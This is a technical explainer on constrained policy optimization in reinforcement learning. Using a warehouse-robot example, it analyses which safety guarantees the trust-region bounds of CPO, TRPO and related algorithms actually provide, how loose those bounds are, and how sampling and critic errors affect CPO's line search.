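# Which safety guarantees survive first-order and clipped updates in constrained policy optimization

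## What does a constrained policy update have to guarantee?

Constrained policy optimization is a branch of reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the constrained version, actions also have a separate cost, and training must increase the reward while keeping the cost under a limit. The usual purpose is safety. For a robot, the reward might measure how well it does its job, and the cost might measure how often it does something dangerous.

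Training consists of many small updates, each replacing the current policy with a slightly different one after a batch of experience. It is hard to know anything about the new policy's constraint cost before it acts. Theory from 2015 and 2017 solves this problem for one kind of update, but most practical algorithms use another kind that requires less computation.

### The decision problem

A policy, written π, gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Every step yields a reward, and the return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards when π acts from the start. A reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost C at each step and a cost limit d. The cost return has the same form as the reward return:

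J_C(π) = E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ]

The feasible set consists of all policies with J_C(π) ≤ d, and the task is to find the one with the highest J(π). A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough here.

Take a robot that collects parcels in a warehouse, part of which is a zone where people work. Parcels earn reward. Each step inside the zone costs 1, much as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, charged their simulated robots 1 for being in an unsafe state. The limit is 25. At the gate the robot either goes round the zone, at no cost, or enters it. Inside it comes to a fork, where a short aisle means 25 unsafe steps and a long aisle, with more parcels, means 125. Suppose the current policy enters with probability 0.2 and then picks the long aisle with probability 0.25. A robot that enters can expect 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 125 = 50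 unsafe steps, so the cost return is 0.2 × 50 = 10, well inside the limit. (These sums leave out the discount to keep the numbers round.)

One could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but nobody knows the right penalty in advance. On a task using a simulated four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 1 produced very unsafe policies, while a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for constraints partly for this reason. By contrast, an engineer can set a limit of 25 unsafe steps before training starts.

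### Why an update needs a surrogate

Suppose an algorithm now proposes a policy that enters the zone with probability 0.4 and takes the long aisle half the time. Entering now means 75 unsafe steps on average, so the true cost return is 0.4 × 75 = 30, which is over the limit. This is easy to calculate only because the example lists every path and its cost. A learning algorithm has only data from the old policy. To measure the new policy's cost, it would have to run the robot under that policy, which would cause the violations the constraint is meant to prevent if the policy is unsafe, and repeat this for every candidate it considers. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) also notes that each check of the constraint needs fresh samples from the new policy.

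Advantages avoid this problem. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in state s, and the cost advantage A_C(s, a) is how much more cost it is expected to incur. At the gate, entering leads to 50 expected unsafe steps against an average of 10, so entering has a cost advantage of +40 and going round has −10. At the fork, the cost advantage is +75 for the long aisle and −25 for the short one.

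A known identity says that the exact change in cost return is the expected sum of the old policy's cost advantages over the states and actions the new policy visits. For the robot, the average advantage under the new policy is 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 10 at the gate and 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 25 = 25 at the fork. The new policy reaches the fork with probability 0.4, so the change is 10 + 0.4 × 25 = 20, and the cost return goes from 10 to 30, as expected.

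The catch is the 0.4 in front of the 25. It is the frequency with which the new policy will reach the fork, and the old data do not contain it. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, call the identity intractable for this reason, since it needs data from the very policy the algorithm is still looking for. A surrogate puts in the old policy's visit frequency instead, here 0.2:

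10 + 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 25

So the surrogate places the proposal exactly at the limit when its real cost is 30. With discounting, and writing π_k for the old policy, the general form is

J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where the states come from π_k's discounted visits and the actions from the new policy. The recorded actions also come from π_k, so the algorithm weights each one by the likelihood ratio π(a|s)/π_k(a|s). Entering the zone has a ratio of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and going round has 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The reward surrogate works the same way with reward advantages.

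Real algorithms also have to estimate the advantages. They do this with a critic, a learned function that predicts future reward or cost from a state. The estimated advantage is roughly the reward or cost that followed an action minus what the critic had predicted. If a cost critic underestimates the cost of the long aisle, the surrogate is too low even without any error from visit frequencies.

### Keeping the new policy close

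The surrogate's error shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller. If the update goes only half as far, to an entry probability of 0.3 and a long-aisle probability of 0.375, the true cost is 18.75 and the surrogate cost is 17.5. Halving the change cuts the error from 5 to 1.25. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) explains that the surrogate matches the true return to first order around the old policy, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true return. Determining how small the step has to be requires a distance between policies and a bound on the error in terms of that distance.

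The sharper error bounds measure the distance between policies by total variation (TV), while the algorithms limit KL divergence. The TV between two policies in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. For the full proposal at the gate, it is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, averaged over the new policy's actions. For the full proposal, it is about 0.10 at the gate and 0.14 at the fork. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), so a small KL guarantees a small TV. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL from the old policy, averaged over the states the old policy visits, is at most a chosen radius δ.

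The trust-region proofs then need three conditions to hold at the new policy:

1. its reward surrogate is no worse than the old policy's;
2. its cost surrogate is within the limit d;
3. its average divergence from the old policy is at most δ.

The robot's proposal meets the cost condition with no margin, and only the divergence condition could exclude it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports a KL of about 0.02 after the first update on a simulated hopping robot, and a radius of that order would exclude the proposal. The bounds apply to any algorithm that enforces all three conditions, but an algorithm that enforces fewer needs another argument for its safety.

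### The algorithms

Eight algorithms come up again and again in this connection.

- TRPO, from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, maximises the reward surrogate inside the trust region and has no cost constraint.
- CPO, from Achiam and colleagues, solves the same problem with the cost surrogate held to the limit.
- PPO, from the 2017 paper, drops the trust region in favour of clipping: a sample stops contributing any gradient once its likelihood ratio has moved past a set range, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the favoured direction.
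- PPO-Lagrangian, one of the baselines of Ray and colleagues, adds a cost penalty to PPO and adapts its weight during training.
- FOCOPS, from Zhang and colleagues, works out the ideal update without asking whether the neural network can represent it, then fits the network to that ideal.
- CUP, from Yang and colleagues, first improves the reward and then projects the result back towards the feasible set.
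- P3O, as Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, describe it, adds to a PPO-like loss a penalty that stays at zero until the cost surrogate passes the limit.
- CRPO, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, is a policy-gradient method whose guarantee concerns the average over a training run.

TRPO and CPO are second-order methods because they use the curvature of the KL divergence to compute the step. PPO, FOCOPS and methods that copy their loss functions are first-order methods, which use only gradients.

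### How strong a guarantee can be

People in this field use "guarantee" to mean very different things. The table ranks these meanings by which policies in a training run they cover, using the robot's limit of 25 as an example.

| Kind of guarantee | What holds | Costs of four successive policies that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy safe | Every policy in training has J_C ≤ 25 | 10, 18, 24, 25 |
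| Bounded violation at each update | Every policy has J_C ≤ 25 plus a stated excess, here 3 | 10, 28, 27, 26 |
| Last iterate | The final policy meets the limit, up to a stated error | 10, 60, 45, 25 |
| Average iterate | The mean over all policies meets the limit, up to a stated error | 10, 40, 10, 40 |
| Asymptotic | The cost settles within the limit if training goes on for ever | Any four |
| Heuristic | No theorem covers the update as people run it | Any four |

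The first two kinds are per-update guarantees, since they hold for every policy that training produces. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves the stronger one for a method that adds a multiple of the logarithm of the remaining slack to the reward. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the slack approaches zero, so suitably sized steps keep the policy inside the limit. The guarantee holds only with high probability because the method estimates costs and gradients from samples. The method needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples to come within ε of the best reward, compared with ε⁻⁴ for a leading method that only keeps the average violation at zero.

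CPO's theorem is of the second kind, with an excess that depends on δ. Such a bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, the robot's cost per trip can't exceed 125, so an allowed excess of 100 would rule nothing out. A tight last-iterate guarantee would then be more useful.

Strictly, an average-iterate guarantee applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the run's policies at random and follows it. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that using a mixture policy means storing every intermediate policy, and that the constraint then holds only in expectation over the draw, so any single policy may violate it badly. In the run that alternates between 10 and 40, half the policies are far over the limit even though the average is within it. Practitioners normally deploy the final policy, which an average-iterate guarantee doesn't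 cover. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) start from the same objection in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. Last-iterate theorems exist, but the strong ones cover simple policies. For a method without an inner loop, the best rate that Lu and colleagues prove is about ε⁻³·⁵ gradient evaluations, and it applies to small tabular problems and to policies that are log-linear in fixed features, not to deep networks.

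Milosevic and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, where the constraint must hold throughout training, from safe convergence, where only the final policy must meet it. Which one a user needs depends on where training takes place. A robot that learns among people needs safe exploration. Safe convergence may be enough for a robot that learns in a simulator or for a language model being fine-tuned. The benchmark by Ray and colleagues reflects this distinction by scoring the final policy's cost separately from the average cost over all of training.

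Researchers disagree about whether safe exploration lowers reward. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes methods that stay safe during training as generally more conservative, because they can explore only part of the state space. Milosevic and colleagues deny that safety during training must lower the final reward, and argue that policies get trapped in poor solutions because they reach the constraint limit too early. In the log-barrier case, at least, the number of extra samples needed for safe exploration is explicit.

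Even the strongest of these guarantees concerns only the expected cost. A policy that enters the zone half the time and then takes the long aisle with probability 0.25 has a cost return of exactly 25, so it is feasible. Yet half of its trips cost nothing, three in eight cost 25, and one in eight costs 125, five times the limit. Safe exploration sometimes has a stricter meaning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every state visited during training to satisfy the constraint. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) judge such step-by-step constraints much harder to handle than cumulative ones, and list alternatives in between, such as a cap on the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes. A CMDP can also limit the probability of failure directly if the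 designer assigns a cost of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 to everything else, because the expected cost is then roughly that probability.

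## What does trust-region theory prove about a single update?

In the warehouse example, the proposed policy's surrogate cost was 25, but its true cost was 30. Trust-region theory limits how large such an error can be. The derivation starts from an exact formula for the change in return, replaces the one quantity that can't be known before the new policy runs, and bounds the resulting error. The tightest standard version of this bound is in the CPO paper by Achiam and colleagues.

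### From an exact identity to a bound

Let ρ_π(s) be the share of its discounted time that a policy π spends in state s:

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The identity that gave the robot's exact change in cost, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, is then

J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from ρ_π and a from π.

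The identity uses the old policy's advantages. If V(s) is the old policy's expected cost from state s onwards, the advantage of an action in s is, on average, the immediate cost plus γV(next state) minus V(s). When these terms are added up along one run of the new policy, with the usual discounting, every V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the new policy's cost on that run minus V(s₀), the old policy's expected cost from the same start. Averaged over many runs, this is the difference in cost returns.

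The surrogate uses the old policy's visits in place of the new policy's, so its error is

error = Σ_s [ ρ_π(s) − ρ_{π_k}(s) ] · E_{a∼π}[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

The expectation in this sum is the new policy's mean cost advantage in state s, meaning the extra cost of its mix of actions there compared with the old mix. Achiam and colleagues replace it in every state by its largest absolute value,

ε_C = max_s | E_{a∼π}[ A_C(s, a) ] |,

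which makes the error at most ε_C / (1 − γ) times the total change in visits.

This step can lose a lot of precision. For the robot, the mean cost advantage is 10 at the gate, 25 at the fork and 0 inside the aisles, where it has no choices to make. The true error of 5 comes entirely from the extra visits to the fork. But the new policy also takes 20 more steps per trip in the aisles, and the bound multiplies those by 25 too, which raises the error allowance to more than 500.

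The next task is to limit the change in visits. One can match up the random choices of the two policies so that in state s they pick different actions only with probability TV(s). Once they have picked differently, the new policy may visit entirely different states for the rest of the run, which is worth about 1/(1 − γ) steps after discounting. This reasoning leads to a lemma that Achiam and colleagues prove with matrix algebra:

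Σ_s | ρ_π(s) − ρ_{π_k}(s) | ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ) · E[ TV(s) ], with s drawn from ρ_{π_k}.

The average on the right is over states that the old policy visits, so an algorithm can estimate it from data it already has. The earlier bound in the TRPO paper (Schulman et al.) used the largest TV across all states, which is impractical to enforce when there are many states.

Putting the pieces together gives Corollary 2 of the CPO paper:

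J_C(π) ≤ cost surrogate + 2γ ε_C / (1 − γ)² · E[ TV(s) ]

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because a return adds up costs over that many steps, and the other because displaced visits can last that long. Corollary 1 is the same statement for reward. It says that the true return is at least the reward surrogate minus an error term of the same form, with ε, the largest mean reward advantage, in place of ε_C. (Both follow from a more general theorem in which any function of the state can stand in for V, which becomes important when the critic is wrong.)

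Corollary 3 replaces TV with KL. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2) in each state. Because the square root is concave, Jensen's inequality then gives E[TV] ≤ √(E[KL]/2) when we average over states. TRPO measures KL from the old policy to the new one and CPO measures it from the new policy to the old one, but the inequality holds for both because TV is symmetric.

### What the proofs need

If the average KL is at most δ, the error term is at most √(2δ) · γ ε_C / (1 − γ)². This leads to the two results that people usually mean when they speak of CPO's guarantees. Proposition 1 limits the loss of reward:

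J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k) − √(2δ) · γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Proposition 2 limits the violation:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The proofs are short. CPO's idealised update picks the policy with the highest reward surrogate among all policies in the trust region whose cost surrogate is within the cost limit. If the old policy is within that limit, it is one of these policies, so the new policy's reward surrogate is at least as high as the old policy's, which is condition 1. Combined with the divergence limit (condition 3), condition 1 gives Proposition 1 and the cost condition (condition 2) gives Proposition 2.

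The proofs use only the three conditions. Any policy that meets all three obeys both bounds, even if it was found by gradient steps and isn't the best candidate. We can therefore judge any other method by which conditions its new policy is certain to meet. If a method enforces only the reward and divergence conditions, the bound in Proposition 1 still holds, but the bound in Proposition 2 is not guaranteed. If it doesn't enforce the divergence condition, neither bound is guaranteed.

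The bounds weaken but still apply when an update narrowly misses the surrogate cost limit d or the KL limit δ. If the cost surrogate is d + 2, the cost bound rises by 2. If the average KL is four times δ, the permitted excess cost doubles, because it grows with the square root of the KL.

Even a perfect solver can fail the reward condition if the current policy exceeds the cost limit, which Proposition 2 allows. The current policy is then not a candidate for the next update, and all the candidates may have a worse reward surrogate. In that case the reward bound no longer applies, but the cost bound still does if the trust region contains a policy that meets the cost condition.

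Proposition 2 bounds the excess over the fixed limit d, so the permitted excess does not build up over many updates. Proposition 1 bounds the loss relative to the previous policy, so it does not rule out a run of bad updates that each lose the permitted amount.

### Guaranteed improvement is a property of a different update

Neither proposition guarantees that the new policy is better than the old one or within the limit. A penalised update does guarantee this, and people often mistakenly attribute that guarantee to the trust-region update.

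Schulman and colleagues begin with the penalised form. Write L(π) for the reward surrogate. Their theoretical algorithm maximises

M(π) = L(π) − C · max_s KL(s), where C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)².

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" proves that J(π) ≥ M(π) for every policy, where M is the surrogate return minus a KL penalty. The two are equal at the old policy because the KL is zero there. So if π_{k+1} maximises M, then J(π_{k+1}) ≥ M(π_{k+1}) ≥ M(π_k) = J(π_k), and the return never falls. Achiam and colleagues give a version with a cost constraint. It subtracts a multiple of √KL from the reward surrogate and adds another multiple to the cost surrogate before comparing it with the limit d. If the first policy is within the limit, every later policy is too, and the return never falls. This result belongs in the top row of the ranking of guarantees, where every policy is safe.

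Both papers state that the steps would be too small in practice. At γ = 0.99, TRPO multiplies the largest KL in any state by a penalty coefficient of C = 39,600 · max|A|. A policy change can raise the surrogate by at most 200 · max|A| times the largest TV in any state, and TV is at most √(KL/2). The penalty therefore exceeds any possible gain once the largest KL is above about 1.3 · 10⁻⁵, so improvement is not guaranteed for any larger step. CPO's experiments used a radius of 0.01, nearly 800 times as large.

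The constrained version can stop updating the policy altogether. Its penalty is proportional to √KL, so it shrinks no faster than the gain as the step gets smaller. The exact coefficient depends on ε, which depends on the policy the algorithm is searching for. Fixing ε at its safe maximum, max|A|, makes the penalty at least γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible gain. At γ = 0.99 the penalty is at least 99 times that gain, so the best choice is always to keep the old policy.

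TRPO and CPO therefore replace the penalties with a trust region, which allows much larger steps. But the best policy in a trust region usually lies at its edge, even if the surrogate rises only slightly on the way there, and the error at the edge may be larger than the gain. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) states that the improvement guarantee no longer holds once the trust region replaces the penalty. The theory still bounds how much worse a single update can make the policy. Monotonic improvement is thus already lost in TRPO's trust-region update, before any first-order approximation or clipping, although the loss is sometimes attributed to first-order methods such as PPO.

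The confusion is common in recent papers on training language models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the trust region as a region where theory guarantees monotonic improvement. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) claims the same guarantee for maximising the surrogate while controlling the divergence. The CPO paper is partly responsible. Its abstract claims only near-satisfaction of the constraints, but its survey of earlier work says the method satisfies them throughout training, which Proposition 2 does not show.

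The trust-region update never lowers the return when the advantages are exact, there is no cost constraint, and the policy is a table with separate probabilities for each state. If the new policy had a negative mean advantage in some state that the old policy visits, restoring the old probabilities there would raise the surrogate and lower the KL, so the new policy could not have been the solution to the update. The new policy therefore has no negative mean advantage in any state it visits, and by the performance-difference identity its return is at least as high as the old policy's.

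This argument fails for neural networks because they share parameters between states. A change that helps in common states may lead to worse actions in rare ones, and the new policy may then reach those rare states more often. Even so, Achiam and colleagues report that trust-region steps usually improve the return in practice. The argument doesn't extend to cost, even for tabular policies like the robot's. Its proposal still overshoots the cost limit because the cost condition lets a policy use all the remaining slack.

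### How large the permitted excess is

Take γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which are ordinary settings. The permitted excess is then

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² × ε_C ≈ 1,400 · ε_C.

If ε_C is 0.1, meaning that the new policy's action choices in its worst state raise the expected cost by a tenth of an unsafe step, the proposition allows the cost return to exceed its limit by up to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the cost return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the allowed excess is larger than any possible violation. Reducing it to 1 with the same ε_C would require a δ of about 5 · 10⁻⁷.

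The table repeats the calculation for other discount factors, again with costs of at most 1 per step and ε_C = 0.1.

| γ | Largest possible cost return | Permitted excess at δ = 0.01 | δ needed for an excess of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 | 6 · 10⁻³ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 | 5 · 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 563 | 3 · 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 14,128 | 5 · 10⁻¹¹ |

The bound is informative at γ = 0.9, but few people train with such a short horizon. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. At those settings, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by about 5,600 · ε_C, so ε_C would have to be below 0.002 to keep the excess under 10, the loosest limit. CPO's good behaviour in those experiments is evidence about the algorithm, but the proposition doesn't explain it.

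These figures are somewhat unfair to the theory because they hold ε_C fixed while δ shrinks. If the new policy is the same as the old one in some state, its mean advantage there is zero, and in general

ε_C ≤ 2 · max|A_C| · max_s TV(s).

So the error is a product of two distances, the average TV and the largest TV, which fits the earlier finding that halving the robot's step cut the surrogate's error to a quarter. If an algorithm kept the KL below δ in every state, the excess would be at most 2δγ · max|A_C| / (1 − γ)². With cost advantages of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, a δ of 5 · 10⁻⁵ would limit the excess to at most 1. This δ is still small, but it is a hundred times the radius in the table.

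However, a limit on the average KL divergence does not limit the largest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* with an example where the KL is 1 at a state the old policy visits with probability p, and 0 everywhere else. As p goes to zero, so does the average KL, but the largest KL stays at 1.

The difference between average and per-state KL could easily matter for safety. Suppose a robot spends one step in a thousand at the top of a staircase, and its old policy drives forward there one time in a thousand. A new policy that always drives forward there has a KL of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 in that state. Averaged over all states, this is 0.007, which is within a trust region of radius 0.01. Yet ε_C is almost the full cost advantage of driving down the stairs. Schulman and colleagues call the average KL a heuristic approximation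 to the per-state limit, and report that the two performed similarly in their experiments. Those experiments measured reward, though, and cost constraints are often meant to prevent harm in rare states.

In language-model training, the number of tokens T in a response plays the role of 1/(1 − γ), because there is usually no discounting. For a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL of at most 10⁻⁴ at every token and a reward that never exceeds 1, Li and colleagues calculate that the classical bound allows a surrogate error of up to 1,677. They then derive tighter bounds that grow more slowly with T. The best of these gives 8.2 in the same example, or 4.1 with more detailed information about the divergence, but both values are still larger than the whole range of the reward.

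Qi and colleagues give a bound for language models that depends only on an average divergence. The error is at most 4 · max|R| times the expected sum of the TVs over a response, where R is the reward. This avoids the problem of rare states, but the bound can never prove that an update helps, because the surrogate's gain is at most 2 · max|R| times the same sum, which is half the error bound. To prove improvement, the error term has to shrink faster than the gain as the policies get closer, and the known bounds need some control over the largest divergence to achieve this.

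### Long-run averages instead of discounted sums

Constraining the long-run average cost per step removes the discount that produces the 1/(1 − γ) factor, but letting γ approach 1 in the discounted bounds doesn't give a useful bound for this case. Zhang and Ross show that the error term goes to infinity even after the returns are rescaled to converge to averages. Dai and Gluzman (2021) add in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* that trust-region methods perform best with discount factors close to 1, where the bounds provide the least justification for using them.

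The solution is to replace the worst-case length of a disturbance with a measure of how quickly the environment recovers from one. Zhang and Ross use Kemeny's constant, κ. Pick a target state at random, in proportion to how often the policy visits each state in the long run. Then κ is the expected number of steps to reach the target, and it turns out to be the same from every starting state. It is small if the robot can get anywhere quickly and large if it can get stuck. In the average-cost version of Proposition 2, the excess is

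√(2δ) · (κ − 1) · ε_C.

With δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, this is about 0.014 · (κ − 1) per step. Since costs are at most 1 per step, the bound is informative only if κ is below about 70. The corresponding factor in the discounted case is γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. So the average-cost bound is tighter, sometimes much tighter, in environments that mix quickly, but a warehouse with a door that jams for hours would have a very large κ. The designer can't choose κ like a discount factor. Zhang and Ross consider κ impractical to calculate for large problems, and they tune δ by hand.

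Dai and Gluzman connect the two settings with a single bound that changes smoothly with γ and stays finite in the limit. Their constant measures how much a small change in the transition probabilities can shift long-run state visits. They prove that no smaller constant works in an inequality of that form.

*ACPO* (Average-Constrained Policy Optimization; Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) applies this approach to constraints. It keeps CPO's three conditions but uses average-cost advantages. Its theorem also covers updates that start from a policy over the limit, by adding to δ a term that grows with the square of the current violation. On a task in which a simulated point-mass gathers objects, ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than CPO, with no more constraint violation.

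ACPO's published constant is too small for environments that mix slowly. It uses (1 − λ)^(−1/2) instead of κ − 1, where λ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix that approaches 1 as mixing slows. For example, a robot might move between two rooms. Its slow action changes rooms with probability 0.001 per step, and its fast action with probability 0.5. The old policy always uses the slow action, and the new one uses the fast action in the first room with probability 0.002. The average TV is only 0.001, but the share of time in the first room falls from one half to one third, a shift of 0.17. ACPO's constant is about 22 here, so its bound on the shift is only 0.022. The bound with κ − 1 is 0.5, so the version by Zhang and Ross is safer to rely on.

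### Limits on the chance of a high cost

The same theory extends to constraints on more than the mean cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) limits the probability that the cost of a run exceeds a threshold. It uses Cantelli's inequality, by which a quantity with variance σ² exceeds its mean by λ or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + λ²). This bound holds for any distribution, so it can be far above the true probability. The warehouse robot's original policy has a mean cost of 10 and a variance of 775, so the bound on the chance of 25 or more unsafe steps is 775/(775 + 15²) ≈ 0.78, while the true chance is 0.2.

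Tangri and Calliess rewrite the squared cost of a run as a discounted sum of per-step terms so that a surrogate can estimate the variance. They then prove a worst-case violation theorem similar to Proposition 2. The theorem's bound on the excess in mean cost is the same as CPO's. Its bound on the excess in the Cantelli constraint has the same factor of about 1,400 at ordinary settings, and part of it is also multiplied by 19 if the tolerated probability is 5%. In their experiments, only their method reliably met the constraint in all three environments, so this algorithm, too, does much better than its theorem guarantees.

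Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the bound loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless δ shrinks to match. They also note that, like CPO's bounds, it leaves out any error from estimating advantages and costs from sampled runs. In practice, an algorithm can check the reward and cost conditions only on its own estimates, so a policy that passes may still fail on the true surrogates.

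## How much of that proof does the second-order algorithm keep?

The propositions describe the exact solution of an optimisation problem whose expectations are known exactly. CPO, as Achiam and colleagues ran it, solves a simplified version of that problem on a batch of data, then tests the solution before adopting it. Because the simplifications could break any of the three conditions, the guarantee depends on that test.

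### From a batch of data to a proposal

Each update begins with 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience from the current policy. From this batch, CPO estimates how the policy's parameters affect three quantities. The vector g is the gradient of the reward surrogate, b is the gradient of the cost surrogate, and the matrix H is the curvature of the average KL. It also estimates c, the current cost return minus the limit d. Writing x for the change in the parameters, it then solves

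maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The second-order algorithm replaces both surrogates with linear approximations. The KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation because its value and gradient are both zero at the old policy.

A network may have thousands of parameters, but with one constraint the dual of this problem has only two unknowns. These are the multipliers λ, a price on distance, and ν, a price on cost. Achiam and colleagues give a formula for both, and the proposed step is

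x = (1/λ) · H⁻¹(g − νb).

If no step in the trust region could reach the cost limit, ν is zero and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. Otherwise, CPO subtracts enough of the cost gradient, weighted by ν, to keep the linearised cost within the limit. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it takes too much computation. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b from a series of products of H with vectors. The open-source library FSRL stops after at most ten of these products.

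Suppose the warehouse robot's two parameters are the log-odds of entering the zone and of taking the long aisle. The earlier proposal, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, then has a linearised cost of just under 22. With a limit of 22, the solver would treat it as feasible even though its cost surrogate is 25.

### The acceptance test

CPO therefore ends each update with a backtracking line search. It tries the full step, then shorter steps in the same direction until one passes a test on the batch. If each attempt is 0.8 times as long as the last, the robot's second candidate enters with probability 0.354 and takes the long aisle with probability 0.445. Its cost surrogate is 21.6, so it passes the cost test, but its true cost is 24.6. (A realistic KL radius would shorten the step further.) The line search has removed the linearisation error but not the error from changed visits, which Proposition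 2 bounds.

The line search in the paper's pseudocode enforces sample estimates of the cost and divergence constraints. The pseudocode doesn't mention the reward condition, because reward is the objective. Later implementations do test it. When the current policy is within the cost limit, OmniSafe (2023), another open-source library, accepts a candidate only if the estimated reward surrogate has not fallen, the estimated cost surrogate has risen by no more than the available slack, and the average KL is within the radius. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a test of the same form for a method that limits the highest single-step cost in an episode. *SB-TRPO* (2025) checks only the KL and whether the cost surrogate has risen, so its test alone does not support the reward bound.

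The propositions cover any policy that meets the three conditions, and the line search tests the candidate itself. Errors from Taylor approximation and conjugate gradients therefore affect which candidates the algorithm proposes and how many it rejects, but not whether the bounds hold for a candidate that passes. OmniSafe runs the test with gradient computation switched off, so the test uses no derivatives. A first-order proposal that passed it would get the same bounds, with the same exposure to estimation error.

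Such a proposal also has a good chance of passing once it is short enough. If the old policy has some slack, a very short step in any direction meets the cost and divergence conditions, and it also meets the reward condition if the direction has a positive product with g. If the old policy is at the cost limit, the direction must also not raise the cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) proves a related result: if the objective is smooth, a backtracking search gives steady improvement from any nonzero step the method's projection produces. Shortened steps stay feasible in that method because the local feasible set is convex. A neural policy's cost surrogate does not guarantee a convex feasible set, so CPO has to test the cost again at every candidate.

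The second-order solver contributes efficiency. It accounts for how strongly each parameter changes the policy, so it can propose larger steps that still pass the test.

### Errors that the test can't catch

The FOCOPS paper lists three sources of error in CPO: sampling, Taylor approximation and conjugate gradients. Zhang and colleagues say that these errors force CPO to take extra recovery steps, which waste samples and don't always work, and that FOCOPS eliminates the last two. This is a fair criticism of CPO's efficiency, since the line search may shrink a poor proposal to almost nothing and waste the batch. But eliminating those two errors doesn't improve the guarantee, because CPO's line search already keeps them out of the bound. Sampling error affects FOCOPS as well. The list also omits the critic's errors, which enter every estimated advantage.

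Experiments in the CPO paper show why critic and sampling errors are more serious. Achiam and colleagues estimated advantages with a method that has a setting from 0 to 1. At 1 it relies on the costs that followed an action, and at lower values more on the critic's predictions. With the setting for cost at 1, the algorithm greatly overestimated the cost gradient on the ant and humanoid robots and took unsafe steps. The line search didn't prevent this, presumably because it used the same faulty advantages. Settings of 0.5 and 0.92 both worked.

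Even with a perfect critic, the algorithm would have to estimate the cost return from a finite batch. Suppose the warehouse robot's true cost return is 29 against the limit of 25, because it enters the zone with probability 0.58 and then takes the long aisle a quarter of the time. Costs vary so much between trips that the average over 100 trips is 25 or less about one time in six. The algorithm would then treat the unsafe policy as safe. CPO's batches for the humanoid held only about 50 full-length runs.

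CPO also tests its candidates on the same batch it used to compute the proposed step. If that batch happens to underestimate an action's constraint cost, the step moves towards that action, and the same error makes the step look better in the test than it is. Testing on separate data would remove this bias but would need more samples.

With enough data, a sampled check can support a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates how many episodes are enough to make the next policy safe with a chosen probability. The number grows with the variance of the estimates and with the inverse square of a safety margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many episodes. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) likewise bounds the probability of failure at every update, with confidence 1 − ω. Its line search tests the sampled KL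 and keeps the old policy if no candidate passes. CPO uses a fixed batch size without a calculation of this kind.

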